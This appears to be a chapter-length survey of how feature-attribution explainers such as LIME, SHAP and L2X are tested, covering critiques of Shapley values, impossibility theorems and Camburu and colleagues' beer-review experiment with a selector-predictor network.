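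The same sort of artifact can mislead a feature-selective explainer. A companion model scores only the taste, and for "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing" it relies on the first "amazing". But deleting "smell" makes the second "amazing" attach to "Tastes", which yields the same score, so "Tastes" with the second "amazing" is also a minimal sufficient subset. The Shapley values are more informative here because they assign 0.42 to the first "amazing" and 0.08 to the second.

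Some predictions have more than one minimal sufficient subset. In "Tastes good, refreshing", "Tastes" with either opinion word produces the taste score of 0.6, so both {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing} qualify. L2X returns only one set. An explainer called SIS returns several, but they cannot overlap, so it would miss the second set here because both contain "Tastes". The Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each opinion word, which don't show whether the model needed both opinion words or only one.

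Camburu and colleagues suggest reading the two kinds of explanation together. For the review with "good" and "nice", a reader could then conclude that "nice" was enough for the prediction and that "good" was redundant here but affects the model's predictions elsewhere. They also expect the same difficulties in neural networks, which sometimes learn to rely on simple combinations of words. That seems likely, since the difficulties follow from the definitions and will appear wherever a network has learned a rule of this form, but hand-written rules cannot show how often that happens.

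### High Shapley values for logically irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang, who work in formal logic, make a more serious criticism of Shapley values in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023). They argue that these values can give the most weight to a feature that has no bearing on the prediction. Their argument depends on a precise definition of "no bearing".

Let m be the target model and v the input. A set X of features guarantees the prediction if

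for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then m(x) = m(v)

In other words, the prediction stays the same as long as the features in X keep their values, whatever happens to the rest. If no feature can be dropped from X without losing this guarantee, X is an abductive explanation. This is stricter than the minimal sufficient subset, because the other features may take any value, whereas Camburu and colleagues only delete them. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant if it belongs to none. An irrelevant feature is also missing from every minimal set of features that could be changed to alter the prediction.

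The main example is a decision tree with four features, each of which is 0 or 1. The tree outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. The tree could represent an alarm with an arming switch and three sensors, where feature 1 = 0 means the alarm is armed. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the alarm is armed but no sensor has detected anything, so the output is 0 (silence).

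The three sensors together guarantee this output. If they all stay at 0, the alarm is silent whether or not it is armed. If any one of them is free to change, it could set off the alarm, so all three are needed. Because they form the only abductive explanation, the sensors are relevant and the arming switch is irrelevant.

To calculate the Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang average the output over all settings of the absent features, with every setting equally likely. The arming switch is equally likely to be added after zero, one, two or three sensors are known to be quiet.

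| Sensors already known to be quiet | Average output before adding the switch | Average output after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The mean increase is (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0) / 4 = 0.1719, which is the Shapley value of the switch. All four values must sum to the output minus the overall average, 0 − 3/16 = −0.1875. The three sensors are interchangeable, so each has a value of (−0.1875 − 0.1719) / 3 = −0.1198. The switch therefore ranks first by absolute value, even though it is the irrelevant feature.

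Part of the reason is that the sensors share the credit for the silence, while no other feature shares the switch's effect. The sensors' combined value is −0.3594, about twice the size of the switch's value, which a ranking of single features does not show.

The 0.1719 is positive because arming the alarm makes a 1 more likely, so one could argue that a reader who pays attention to signs would not take it as a reason for the 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that the switch has no role in changing this prediction either. They also found cases this defense does not cover, in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

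#### How often this happens

Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. Each function has 16 possible inputs, which makes 1,048,544 predictions in total. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. In 11.65%, this happens between features whose scores have the same sign. In 1.90%, an irrelevant feature ranks first for at least one input.

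These percentages make the problem look more common than it is for a single prediction, because a function counts if even one of its 16 inputs is affected. The paper also gives totals, but it is not obvious what they count. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), which contains an earlier version of the enumeration, helps to settle this. For six datasets, it lists both the total number of cases in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one and the percentage of predictions affected. The two agree only if each affected prediction counts once. Counted this way, the 105,184 cases among the four-feature functions are 10.0% of predictions. The 1,664 cases in which an irrelevant feature ranks first must also be predictions, since only one feature can be first, and they make up 0.16%. The totals for irrelevant features with any non-zero value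 must count features instead, because in the datasets they exceed the number of predictions.

Neither set of rates applies to models that people use. The enumeration treats all functions as equally likely, and most of them follow no pattern that a person would want to model. On decision trees trained on the six datasets, Huang and Marques-Silva found an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one in 3.1% to 59.4% of predictions, depending on the dataset. This happened in 995 of the 3,200 predictions overall, or 31%, which is three times the rate in the enumeration. In one dataset, irrelevant features made up most of the top three in 25.8% of predictions. But these datasets are artificial, with six to ten yes-or-no features, and the rates vary too much between them for the average to mean much.

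In a further paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that for any number of features from four upward, some function and input exist for which an irrelevant feature ranks first. Their construction amounts to adding sensors to the alarm. With nine sensors, the switch would have a Shapley value of 0.099 and each sensor −0.012, so the gap widens as more sensors share the credit. The proof does not show how often training produces such functions.

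These results all concern exact Shapley values. On the trained trees, Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the exact values with the output of the SHAP software, which ranked the features in the same order in only 3.53% of predictions. In more than 70%, it had over four pairs of features in the wrong order. This is surprising because ten features have only 1,024 subsets, and the software could evaluate them all. The errors may come from the sample of inputs that SHAP used to fill in absent features. Some may also be trivial, since functions this symmetrical often give several features almost the same value, so a tiny error can reverse their order.

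### The value function and the corrected scores

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) narrows that criticism to the value function. It argues that the Shapley formula is not at fault, because the formula only divides up whatever the value function supplies.

A model with two yes-or-no features shows what they mean. It outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, it outputs 1.5 if feature 2 is 1 and −0.5 if feature 2 is 0. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and feature 1 alone guarantees it. With averages as the value function, we get:

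- v(no features) = 0.75
- v(feature 1) = 1
- v(feature 2) = 1.25
- v(both) = 1

The value rises by 0.25 when feature 1 is added first and falls by 0.25 when it is added second, so feature 1's Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 is irrelevant but gets 0.25. All of that comes from inputs where feature 1 is 0, although feature 1 is 1 in the input being explained. By changing the model's outputs for those other inputs, one can give feature 2 any score while feature 1's score stays at 0 and the model behaves the same whenever feature 1 is 1.

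Choosing a fixed reference input does not necessarily help. If missing features are set to zero in this example, feature 1 gets 0.5 and feature 2 gets 1, so the irrelevant feature still ranks first. The problem also occurs with continuous features. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with two continuous inputs and a continuous output in which the only relevant feature again gets a Shapley value of 0.

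The proposed remedy keeps the Shapley formula and replaces the value function:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

Under this definition, an irrelevant feature always scores 0. For the alarm, v(S) is 1 only if S contains all three sensors. Whichever sensor comes last gets the credit, so each sensor scores 1/3 and the arming switch scores 0. For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", if each word can only be present or absent, "very" and "good" score 1/2 each and "nice" scores 0. The corrected scores thus address the same question as the minimal sufficient subset, but as a feature-additive explanation.

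Corrected scores cannot be negative, because fixing another feature never removes a guarantee, so they can't show which features pushed against a prediction. They also always add up to 1, so they don't divide the model's output among the features.

For a numerical output, the user must also decide how large a difference counts as a different prediction. In the movie review, a tolerance of 0.1 leaves the scores just given unchanged. With a tolerance of 0.25, "nice" alone would guarantee an acceptable prediction, because the model gives every text containing it at least 0.7. Its corrected score would rise from 0 to 2/3, and those of "very" and "good" would fall to 1/6 each, reversing the ranking even though the model and the review are the same.

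The guarantee is also hard to check, since its definition covers every possible input. Fast algorithms exist for some simple types of model. For complex ones, Marques-Silva and colleagues offer a program called nuSHAP that checks only a sample of inputs, such as the training data. They acknowledge that its results are exact for the sample but may differ from those for the model. The difference could be large for text. If a review contains a word that no other review in the sample contains, that word alone "guarantees" the prediction within the sample, however little the model depends on it.

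Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven datasets, measuring how far the two programs agreed on the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the two. Since the programs use different value functions, low agreement shows that the choice of value function matters in practice, but it does not show which program is right.

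### Whether users mean "irrelevant" in the logical sense

The case against Shapley values rests on the claim that a logically irrelevant feature is unimportant, but "unimportant" may have more than one meaning. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, use that term for a precise definition of an unimportant feature, and show that several such definitions are in common use and can contradict each other. The table adapts four of them to yes-or-no features, adds the logical definition, and applies all five to the arming switch.

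| Sense | The feature is irrelevant if | Is the arming switch irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Global functional | Changing it alone never alters the output for any input | No |
| Local functional | Changing it alone does not alter the output for this input | Yes |
| Marginal statistical | Knowing its value reveals nothing about the output | No |
| Conditional statistical | Knowing its value reveals nothing beyond what the other features reveal | No |
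| Logical (Marques-Silva and Huang) | It belongs to no abductive explanation of this prediction | Yes |

The sense a user needs depends on the purpose. Suppose a lender's model rejects applicants who have a low income or live in a certain district, and half of all applicants meet each condition independently. For an applicant with a low income who lives elsewhere, income alone guarantees rejection, so the district is logically irrelevant. But with the average prediction as the value function, the Shapley values for rejection are 0.375 for income and −0.125 for the district.

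This applicant's notice should mention only income, so the logical definition gives the right result for it. An auditor checking whether the model discriminates by district would find the −0.125 more useful, because it shows that district affects the model's output for someone. The corrected score for this applicant would be 0, which would not reveal that effect. The criticism therefore applies to the notice but not to the audit.

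Raskutti and colleagues make a similar point about fairness, whose definition has been disputed for longer. Three definitions each require a protected attribute to be irrelevant, but in different senses. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute, individual fairness requires similar people to get similar predictions, and counterfactual fairness requires that changing the attribute itself would not change the prediction.

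A Shapley value of 0 is poor evidence that a model ignores a feature. A feature always scores 0 if adding it never changes the value function, but it can also score 0 because positive and negative effects cancel, as they did for feature 1 in the two-feature model above. Raskutti and colleagues note that nobody seems to have established how common such cancellation is for Shapley values based on interventions. In the enumeration by Marques-Silva and Huang, which used averages over four yes-or-no features, 11.90% of the functions have an input for which a relevant feature scores exactly 0.

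A non-zero score is better evidence, but only with a suitable value function. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a beer review contains "creamy" and 0 otherwise, and that half of all reviews contain both "creamy" and "smooth" while half contain neither. With a marginal value function, which fills in missing words without regard to the remaining ones, the Shapley values for a review with both words are 0.5 for "creamy" and 0 for "smooth". With a conditional value function, they are 0.25 each, because any review that contains "smooth" also contains "creamy". An auditor who saw the second result could wrongly conclude that the model uses "smooth".

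Value functions based on prediction error can raise the same problem. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which one feature influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third influences the outcome directly. Once the third feature is known, the first does not make predictions any more accurate. It still gets a non-zero Shapley value because it is useful in subsets that lack the third. This credit may or may not be an error, depending on whether the user is asking about the full set of features or an average over smaller ones.

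### Impossibility theorems for feature-additive explanations

A user who knows exactly what a Shapley value means may still want to infer something else from it, such as whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such inferences are possible in general. The paper treats the user's conclusion like a medical test result, with a sensitivity (the chance of detecting a behavior that the model has) and a specificity (the chance of correctly ruling out a behavior that the model lacks). A user who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on each, for a total of 1.

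The theorems assume that the explainer is complete, which is another name for local accuracy, and linear. Linear means that if one model is the sum of two others, its explanation weights are the sums of theirs. Exact Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorems also require the set of possible models to be varied enough that models can behave differently near the input and still get the same explanation weights. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

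Under these assumptions, no method of drawing conclusions from the weights can guarantee that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, so in the worst case the user does no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this result to inferring a model's behavior near an input, detecting reliance on spurious features, and recourse, which means advising people how to change an unfavorable prediction.

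A model with one feature is enough to show why. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and compare the models m₁(x) = x and m₂(x) = 1 − x. At x = 0.5, both output 0.5, which is also their average output, so any complete method must give x a weight of 0 in both models. But a slight increase in x raises the output of m₁ and lowers that of m₂, so a user cannot tell from the 0 which way the output will change. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend the argument to models with many features.

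This example cannot arise with a single word, which is either present or absent, but combinations of words can have the same effect. The two models for "The movie was good, it was actually nice" had identical Shapley values, but deleting "good" changed the score of only one. A user could not have learned from those values whether the deletion would change the score.

The theorems cover the worst case and do not show how often trained networks behave this way. They also depend on the range of possible models. For example, a user who knows that the model is linear can work out the direction of a feature's effect from the sign of its weight and whether the feature is above or below its average. The theorems concern particular inferences about behavior, so they do not contradict the claim that Shapley values correctly give an average over subsets.

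The theorems do not cover LIME or L2X, because LIME's weights need not add up to the difference from a baseline and L2X returns no weights. This does not show that they do better. To answer a specific question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of running the model on altered inputs and observing the output. For example, to find out whether deleting "good" matters, one can delete it and run the model again.

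## The experiment with words the network did not use

We know exactly how the rule models reach a score, but they are far simpler than the networks that people want explained. For a deep network trained on real text, nobody has a full list of reasons to check an explanation against, so Camburu and colleagues relied on partial knowledge in their 2019 experiment. Their network passes only some of a review's words to its final stage. They looked for reviews in which the words it did not pass on seemed to make no difference, and counted how often LIME, SHAP and L2X ranked one of those words too high. This count does not depend on anyone's opinion about which words a good network should use.

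### The two stages of the beer network

Lei and colleagues designed the network to predict BeerAdvocate ratings. Camburu and colleagues call it the RCNN, after its recurrent convolutional layers. Its first stage, the selector, reads the whole review in both directions and gives each token a probability of being selected. During training, it samples tokens according to these probabilities. After training, it selects every token whose probability is at least 0.5. The second stage, the predictor, receives only the selected tokens and outputs the rating.

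Nobody tells the selector which words to choose. The two stages train together to minimize

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (selected tokens) + λ₂ × (switches)

where a switch is a place at which a selected token stands next to an unselected one. The λ₁ term keeps the selection short, and the λ₂ term favors phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. A separate phrase in the middle of a review adds two switches, so it costs as much as four extra words. If three useless words stand between two useful ones, the selector therefore saves by selecting all five, and a selection can easily contain filler such as "a" or "the".

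Lei and colleagues compared the selections with 994 reviews in which annotators had marked which aspect each sentence was about. In their best version, 96.3% of the words selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1% for aroma and 80.2% for palate. The selections look sensible, but this does not show that the network ignored the rest of the review, because the selector processes the entire review before selecting words.

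### Handshakes and the filter against them

A selector can use its choice of words to pass on information about words it leaves out. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake and illustrate it with a network that applies the first matching rule:

1. If the review contains "very good", select "very" and output 1.
2. If it contains "not good", select "not" and output 0.1.
3. If it contains "good", select "good" and output 0.8.
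4. Otherwise, select nothing and output 0.5.

For "The movie was very good", the predictor receives only "very". But "good" was essential, since without it the output would have been 0.5. A test that treated every unselected word as unused would penalize an explainer for correctly naming "good". L2X can send a similar signal by encoding a label in the position of a single pixel, but here the signal passes between two parts of the target model.

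To exclude handshakes, Camburu and colleagues fed the selected words back into the network as if they were a complete review. They kept the original review only if the selector chose all of those words again. If S(x) is the selection from review x, the condition is

S(S(x)) = S(x)

When the condition holds, the predictor receives the same input both times, so the selected words alone yield the same score as the full review. The "very good" example fails the condition because the selector, given only "very", chooses nothing. The score falls from 1 to 0.5, so the filter drops the review.

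The filter also drops many harmless reviews. For example, the selector might leave out a "the" at the edge of a phrase the second time, with no real effect on the rating. Camburu reports in her thesis that the two scores were often very close even when the two selections differed. The removal of 72% of the aroma reviews therefore does not show that 72% contained handshakes.

### The reviews that remained

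Because selections contain filler, an explainer should not lose points for ranking a selected "the" below an unselected word. Camburu and colleagues therefore looked for selected tokens that obviously mattered. They removed one selected token at a time, ran the predictor on the rest, and called the token clearly relevant if

|predictor(S(x) without the token) − predictor(S(x))| ≥ 0.1

Drinkers can give half stars on a five-star scale, so the smallest step between two ratings is 0.1 of the full scale. The researchers then dropped every review without a clearly relevant token.

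| | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped by the handshake filter | 15.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% |
| Of the rest, dropped for lack of a clearly relevant token | 73.2% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| Reviews kept | 20,508 | 7,621 | 16,494 |
| Average tokens per review | 145 | 139 | 153 |
| Average selected tokens | 16.9 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Average clearly relevant tokens | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| Average unselected tokens | 121 | 123 | 137 |

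Between about a tenth and a quarter of the reviews remained after both steps, depending on the aspect. They are not a random sample, because each contains at least one word, and rarely more than two, that moves the predictor's output by a full rating step. These reviews might be easier to explain than the ones the researchers dropped, in which the score presumably depends on many words that each contribute a little. The error rates therefore apply to predictions that depend on one or two words.

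### Three ways of counting errors

The test requires every clearly relevant token to rank above every unselected one. It makes no demand about the other selected tokens, because they could be either important or filler. Camburu and colleagues report three measures:

- First-place errors: the percentage of reviews in which the explainer's top token is an unselected one.
- Misranked reviews: the percentage in which at least one unselected token ranks above at least one clearly relevant token.
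- Misranked tokens: the average number of unselected tokens that rank above the lowest-ranked clearly relevant token.

Suppose the clearly relevant tokens in a review are "smooth" and "creamy", the tokens "lacing" and "head" are unselected, and an explainer ranks the four in the order "lacing", "smooth", "head", "creamy". The review then counts as a first-place error and as misranked, and it adds two misranked tokens to the average. The table gives the results, with standard deviations in parentheses.

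| Aspect | Measure | LIME | SHAP | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | First-place errors | 4.24% | 4.74% | 6.58% |
| | Misranked reviews | 24.39% | 16.81% | 28.85% |
| | Misranked tokens | 7.02 (24.12) | 1.16 (7.75) | 3.54 (12.66) |
| Aroma | First-place errors | 14.79% | 4.24% | 12.95% |
| | Misranked reviews | 32.08% | 13.53% | 31.61% |
| | Misranked tokens | 12.74 (33.54) | 0.83 (7.10) | 4.41 (16.25) |
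| Palate | First-place errors | 2.92% | 2.65% | 12.77% |
| | Misranked reviews | 13.93% | 9.20% | 29.83% |
| | Misranked tokens | 3.48 (17.38) | 9.25 (9.70) | 3.70 (13.05) |

First-place errors range from 2.65% for SHAP on palate to 14.79% for LIME on aroma. Across all 44,623 reviews, they are 3.9% for SHAP, 5.6% for LIME and 10.0% for L2X.

Camburu and colleagues give no baseline for these rates, but their averages are enough to estimate a rough one. Most tokens in a review are unselected, so a random ranking would put one of them first in over 80% of reviews. It would misrank tokens in nearly every review and place more than 60 unselected tokens above a clearly relevant one. All three explainers do much better, so their rankings contain real information about the network. But an explainer whose top word is wrong in one review out of ten, with no warning about which one, is a poor basis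 for auditing a single prediction.

The averages also understate the errors in the misranked reviews. LIME misranked 32.08% of the aroma reviews, and its average of 12.74 misranked tokens includes the other reviews, which had none. In a misranked review, LIME therefore placed an average of about 40 unselected tokens above a clearly relevant one. The same calculation gives about 14 for L2X and 6 for SHAP.

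#### An impossible entry

One of the numbers for SHAP on palate must be wrong. If only 9.20% of the reviews contain any misranked token, the other 90.80% each contribute zero to the average. For the average to be 9.25, the misranked reviews would need about 100 misranked tokens each. Even if every one of them had exactly the same number, the standard deviation would be

9.25 × √(1/0.092 − 1) ≈ 29

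and any variation among them would make it larger. The reported deviation is 9.70. An average one tenth as large would be compatible with both of the other numbers and would resemble SHAP's results on the other aspects, so a misplaced decimal point is a likely explanation. The same entry appears in Camburu's thesis, and both texts describe SHAP as placing around nine irrelevant tokens too high on palate. That description should be disregarded.

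### Why L2X did poorly

Of the three explainers, only L2X was designed to find the words that suffice for a prediction, which is the kind of ability the test measures. Yet it did worse than SHAP on eight of the nine comparisons, and the ninth is the impossible entry. LIME did better than L2X on five comparisons and worse on four.

Camburu and colleagues suspect that L2X makes these errors because it must select a fixed number of words, k. Chen and colleagues had set k to the true number of relevant features in their synthetic tests, but nobody knows that number for a real network. Camburu and colleagues instead used the average number of tokens that human annotators had highlighted for each aspect, which gave k = 23 for appearance, 18 for aroma and 13 for palate. The network selected about 17, 11 and 9 tokens on average, and only one or two of them were clearly relevant.

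Besides adding surplus words, a large k affects L2X's ranking. L2X is trained to select k words that are informative together, so once the set contains the decisive word, scoring that word above the other 22 improves the training objective little. The first-place measure therefore tests an ordering that the training hardly encourages. It would be fairer to check whether the clearly relevant words are among the k selected ones at all, but neither the paper nor the thesis reports this.

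L2X's results could also have other causes. L2X learns which words to select from how well a second network predicts the score, and never tests its selections on the beer network. Chen and colleagues also presented it for classifiers, whereas the beer network outputs a number. Camburu ran each explainer only once, for lack of time. LIME and SHAP repeat their sampling for every review, so the effects of chance tend to average out over thousands of reviews. L2X trains one selector per aspect, so an unlucky training run would affect every explanation for that aspect. Separating these causes would require varying k and repeating the training.

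### The "gorgeous" review

The review from the opening example is one of the 16,494 palate reviews that remained, and its only selected token, "gorgeous", was also clearly relevant. LIME and SHAP both put "mouthfeel" and "lacing" in the top two places, so each made a first-place error. In the 2019 paper, L2X's explanation consisted of its top 13 tokens (k was 13 for palate) and did not include "gorgeous", so L2X failed on this review even under the fairer question.

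The thesis shows a different L2X ranking for this review, although its table of error rates is identical to the paper's. The two also differ on the settings for LIME and SHAP. The paper reports using the defaults, while the thesis states that Camburu raised the number of samples to 10,000 per review. One of these descriptions is probably inaccurate for the published rates. The number of samples matters because a review of 150 tokens has about 10⁴⁵ subsets, and with a small sample an unimportant word could rank high by chance.

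The review also shows why the result is hard to interpret. SHAP may have ranked "mouthfeel" first because of sampling error, or the ranking may be correct by SHAP's definition of importance. If the network would have based its rating on "mouthfeel" in versions of the review without "gorgeous", then "mouthfeel" should have a high Shapley value even though the network did not use it in the full text. The published results do not show which of these happened.

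### What "zero contribution" means

Camburu and colleagues call the unselected tokens in the surviving reviews zero-contribution tokens. In a short proof, they argue that if an unselected word influenced the score through a handshake, deleting it would change the score. They then delete all the unselected words together, observe that the score stays the same, and conclude that none of them had any influence. This does not follow, because two words can each influence the score even if their effects cancel when both are deleted.

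A small invented network shows the gap. Its selector selects "good" if the review contains both "not" and "bad" or neither of them, and otherwise selects nothing. The predictor outputs 0.8 for "good" and 0.5 for an empty selection. The review "good, not bad" therefore scores 0.8. Removing only "not" or only "bad" lowers the score to 0.5, but removing both leaves it at 0.8, so the review passes the filter and "not" and "bad" count as zero-contribution tokens.

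The exact Shapley value of "not" is 0.05. Adding "not" lowers the score by 0.3 when "good" is present without "bad" (weight 1/6) and raises it by 0.3 when both are present (weight 1/3). It does not change the score in the other two cases, where "good" is absent.

A second invented network outputs 0.9 for a review that contains "very good", 0.85 for any other review that contains "nice", and 0 for the rest. For the review "nice, very good", its selector sends "very" and "good" to the predictor and leaves out "nice". This review also passes the filter, and both selected words are clearly relevant because removing either one drops the predictor's output to 0. The table compares the two networks. "Effect of deletion" is the drop in the score when one word is deleted from the full review.

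| Review | Word | Selected? | Effect of deletion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, not bad | good | Yes | 0.30 | 0.200 |
| | not | No | 0.30 | 0.050 |
| | bad | No | 0.30 | 0.050 |
| nice, very good | very | Yes | 0.05 | 0.167 |
| | good | Yes | 0.05 | 0.167 |
| | nice | No | 0.00 | 0.567 |

In the second review, SHAP would rank "nice" first, and the test would count this as an error on all three measures. Yet 0.567 is the correct Shapley value for "nice". The word is enough for a high score in every shortened version that lacks "very" or "good", while those two words raise the score only when both are present. LIME with a very narrow neighborhood would pass this test, because its weights approach the effects of deleting each word.

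The outcomes are reversed for "good, not bad". Exact Shapley values rank "good" first and pass. LIME with a narrow neighborhood would give all three words the same weight, so their order would depend on chance, and ranking "not" or "bad" first would count as an error. That would be unfair to LIME, because deleting either word lowers the score by 0.3.

These networks are illustrations, and nobody has shown that the trained beer networks contain such rules. Redundancy like that of "nice" seems more likely than exact cancellation, because beer reviews tend to contain several words of praise and the λ₁ term discourages the selector from selecting words it can do without. It is unknown how many of the counted errors have this cause. The error rates also miss some real mistakes, such as ranking a selected but useless "the" first. They are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often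 the explainers misreport the network.

A handshake between the selector and the predictor can also pass the filter. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes a selector that passes on only a comma for one class and only a period for the other, so the predictor can be accurate without seeing any meaningful words. If such a selector passes on a period for a favorable review, the filter will feed the period alone back to the selector, which may well choose it again because nothing else is available. The review then passes the filter. The period would count as clearly relevant and the words of praise as zero-contribution tokens, even though those words determined which punctuation mark the selector chose.

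Such an extreme code is unlikely in the beer networks, which usually select phrases of several words from sentences about the right aspect. But a selector could use a milder version, in which its choice between two sensible phrases gives the predictor information about the rest of the review. EVAL-X, the evaluator that Jethani and colleagues built, could help here because it would be unable to infer a rating from a lone period.

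### Limits and checks in the thesis

Camburu's thesis describes the test more cautiously. It presents the filter only as a check that the selected words are sufficient for the score, and no longer as proof that the unselected words contribute nothing. She calls the whole procedure a sanity test. Errors indicate a problem with an explainer under the feature-selective view of explanation, but finding none does not establish that the explainer is faithful, because nobody knows the correct ranking of all the words. She also warns that the tests are too limited for a full comparison of the three explainers.

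Camburu names two situations in which the test may penalize an explainer unfairly. In one, words cancel each other out. For example, praise for the smell may offset criticism of the taste, and the selector leaves both out. An explainer that reports them is penalized for giving useful information. Camburu expects this to be rare, at least in its worst form, where the word that should have ranked higher is important only because of an artifact of deletion.

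The other situation is a review that contains several sufficient sets of words, when the selector passes on only one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that many possible selections are likely to lead a predictor to the same decision. If an explainer finds a different sufficient set, the test would count it as an error even though the explainer is right that the set is sufficient. Camburu writes that it is unclear how often this happens.

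The thesis proposes three further checks, which it leaves to future work:

- Run the network on the unselected words alone. If the score differs from the score for an empty input, they include words that can influence the network by themselves. This would catch "nice", which scores 0.85 alone.
- Compare that score with the score for the full review. If the two are equal, the unselected words contain another sufficient set.
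- Delete each unselected word separately from the full review. If the score changes, the word belongs to a group that cancels out. This would catch "not" and "bad".

None of the checks is complete. A network might react to "nice" only if the review also contains "tastes". If the selector has selected "tastes" but not "nice", the unselected words will have no effect when the network reads them alone. Deleting words one at a time can fail too. In Camburu's example, either "amazing" or "awesome" cancels out either "horrible" or "awful", so in a review with all four words, no single deletion changes anything. Single deletions would also have no effect on a punctuation code that depended on the general tone of a long review.

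Even so, the checks would take relatively little computation. Deleting each unselected word separately in all 44,623 reviews would take about 5.7 million runs of the beer network, whereas LIME and SHAP, with 10,000 samples per review, each needed about 446 million. The checks could also be limited to SHAP's roughly 1,700 first-place errors, by testing whether the top word has any effect when it is deleted from the review or when the network reads the unselected words alone. If most of these words had an effect, the errors would largely reflect a difference between what SHAP measures and what the test measures. If hardly any did, sampling error would be the more likely cause.

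Further checks would remove more reviews, and the aroma test has already lost most of its data. Camburu suggests recovering some by comparing the two scores in the handshake filter instead of requiring identical selections. The filter would then keep reviews in which the selector only dropped a "the".

The choice of network also limits the result. An explainer's accuracy depends partly on the function it has to explain, so the findings may not hold as widely as Camburu and colleagues expect. They base that expectation on the fact that the explainers work in much the same way on any kind of model. In a network with a hard selection step, deleting one word can change the entire selection and make the score jump. LIME and Kernel SHAP fit linear models, which describe such jumps badly, so both explainers might do better on an ordinary network that responds more smoothly. The experiment shows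 that all three explainers can fail on a real text network of moderate size, but its error rates cannot be applied to other models.

### Later work

Camburu and colleagues published the three tests for others to use, but no later paper appears to have run new explainers on them. Researchers have kept working on selector-predictor networks, mostly to make their selections more reliable. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several fixes for selectors that end up selecting meaningless words. For example, 3PLAYER adds a second predictor that receives only the unselected text, and DAR uses a module trained on full reviews to keep the selection consistent with the complete text.

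The test might work better with networks of this kind. If the selector learned to leave out no words that 3PLAYER's second predictor could use to guess the rating, it would have to pass on redundant words such as "nice", and the test would no longer penalize SHAP for reporting them. Someone would still have to check for handshakes, since a training objective can make them rarer without ruling them out.

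Later work has also tested explainers on networks whose workings are partly known. *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) uses a credit network whose parts convert exactly into if-then rules. For a loan that the network classified as charged off (written off as a loss), the paper compares the active rules with the output of Anchor, an explainer that looks for conditions under which the prediction almost always stays the same. The two did not match, and the paper concludes that post-hoc explainers are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

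That is a strong conclusion to draw from one case, and the case is ambiguous in the same way as the beer reviews. Anchor's conditions could be sufficient for the prediction even if the network reached it through other rules. To test this, one would have to vary the loan's other features while keeping Anchor's conditions fixed, and see whether the prediction changed.

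## Experiments with planted features and planted faults

Camburu and colleagues could tell which words the beer network might have ignored because Lei and colleagues had built it with a selection step. Most networks have no such step, but researchers can still find out what a network relies on if they control its training data. They add a feature that predicts the label, train a network on the altered data, and check that the network's output changes with the feature. An accurate explainer should then identify that feature.

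Explainers are hard to check because researchers must first know which features the network uses. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays taken at a general hospital and at a cancer center. The center prints a small timestamp on its images, and a larger share of its patients have cancer. A network could therefore score well by detecting either timestamps or tumors. An explainer that leaves out the timestamp is wrong if the network relies on timestamps, but right if it recognizes tumors.

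### Synthetic tasks and simulated users

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on four invented tasks. Each input was a list of random numbers, and the probability of a positive label was proportional to exp(f), where f depended on only some of them:

- XOR: f = X₁X₂.
- Orange skin: f = X₁² + X₂² + X₃² + X₄² − 4.
- Nonlinear additive: f = −100 sin(2X₁) + 2|X₂| + X₃ + exp(−X₄).
- Switch: feature 1 determines whether four of the other features set the label by the orange-skin rule or a different four set it by the additive rule.

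They trained a small network on each task and recorded how highly six explainers ranked the true features for 10,000 inputs. L2X did best on the additive and switch tasks. On XOR it tied for best with Kernel SHAP and DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backward through a network's layers. All six were close to perfect on the orange skin task.

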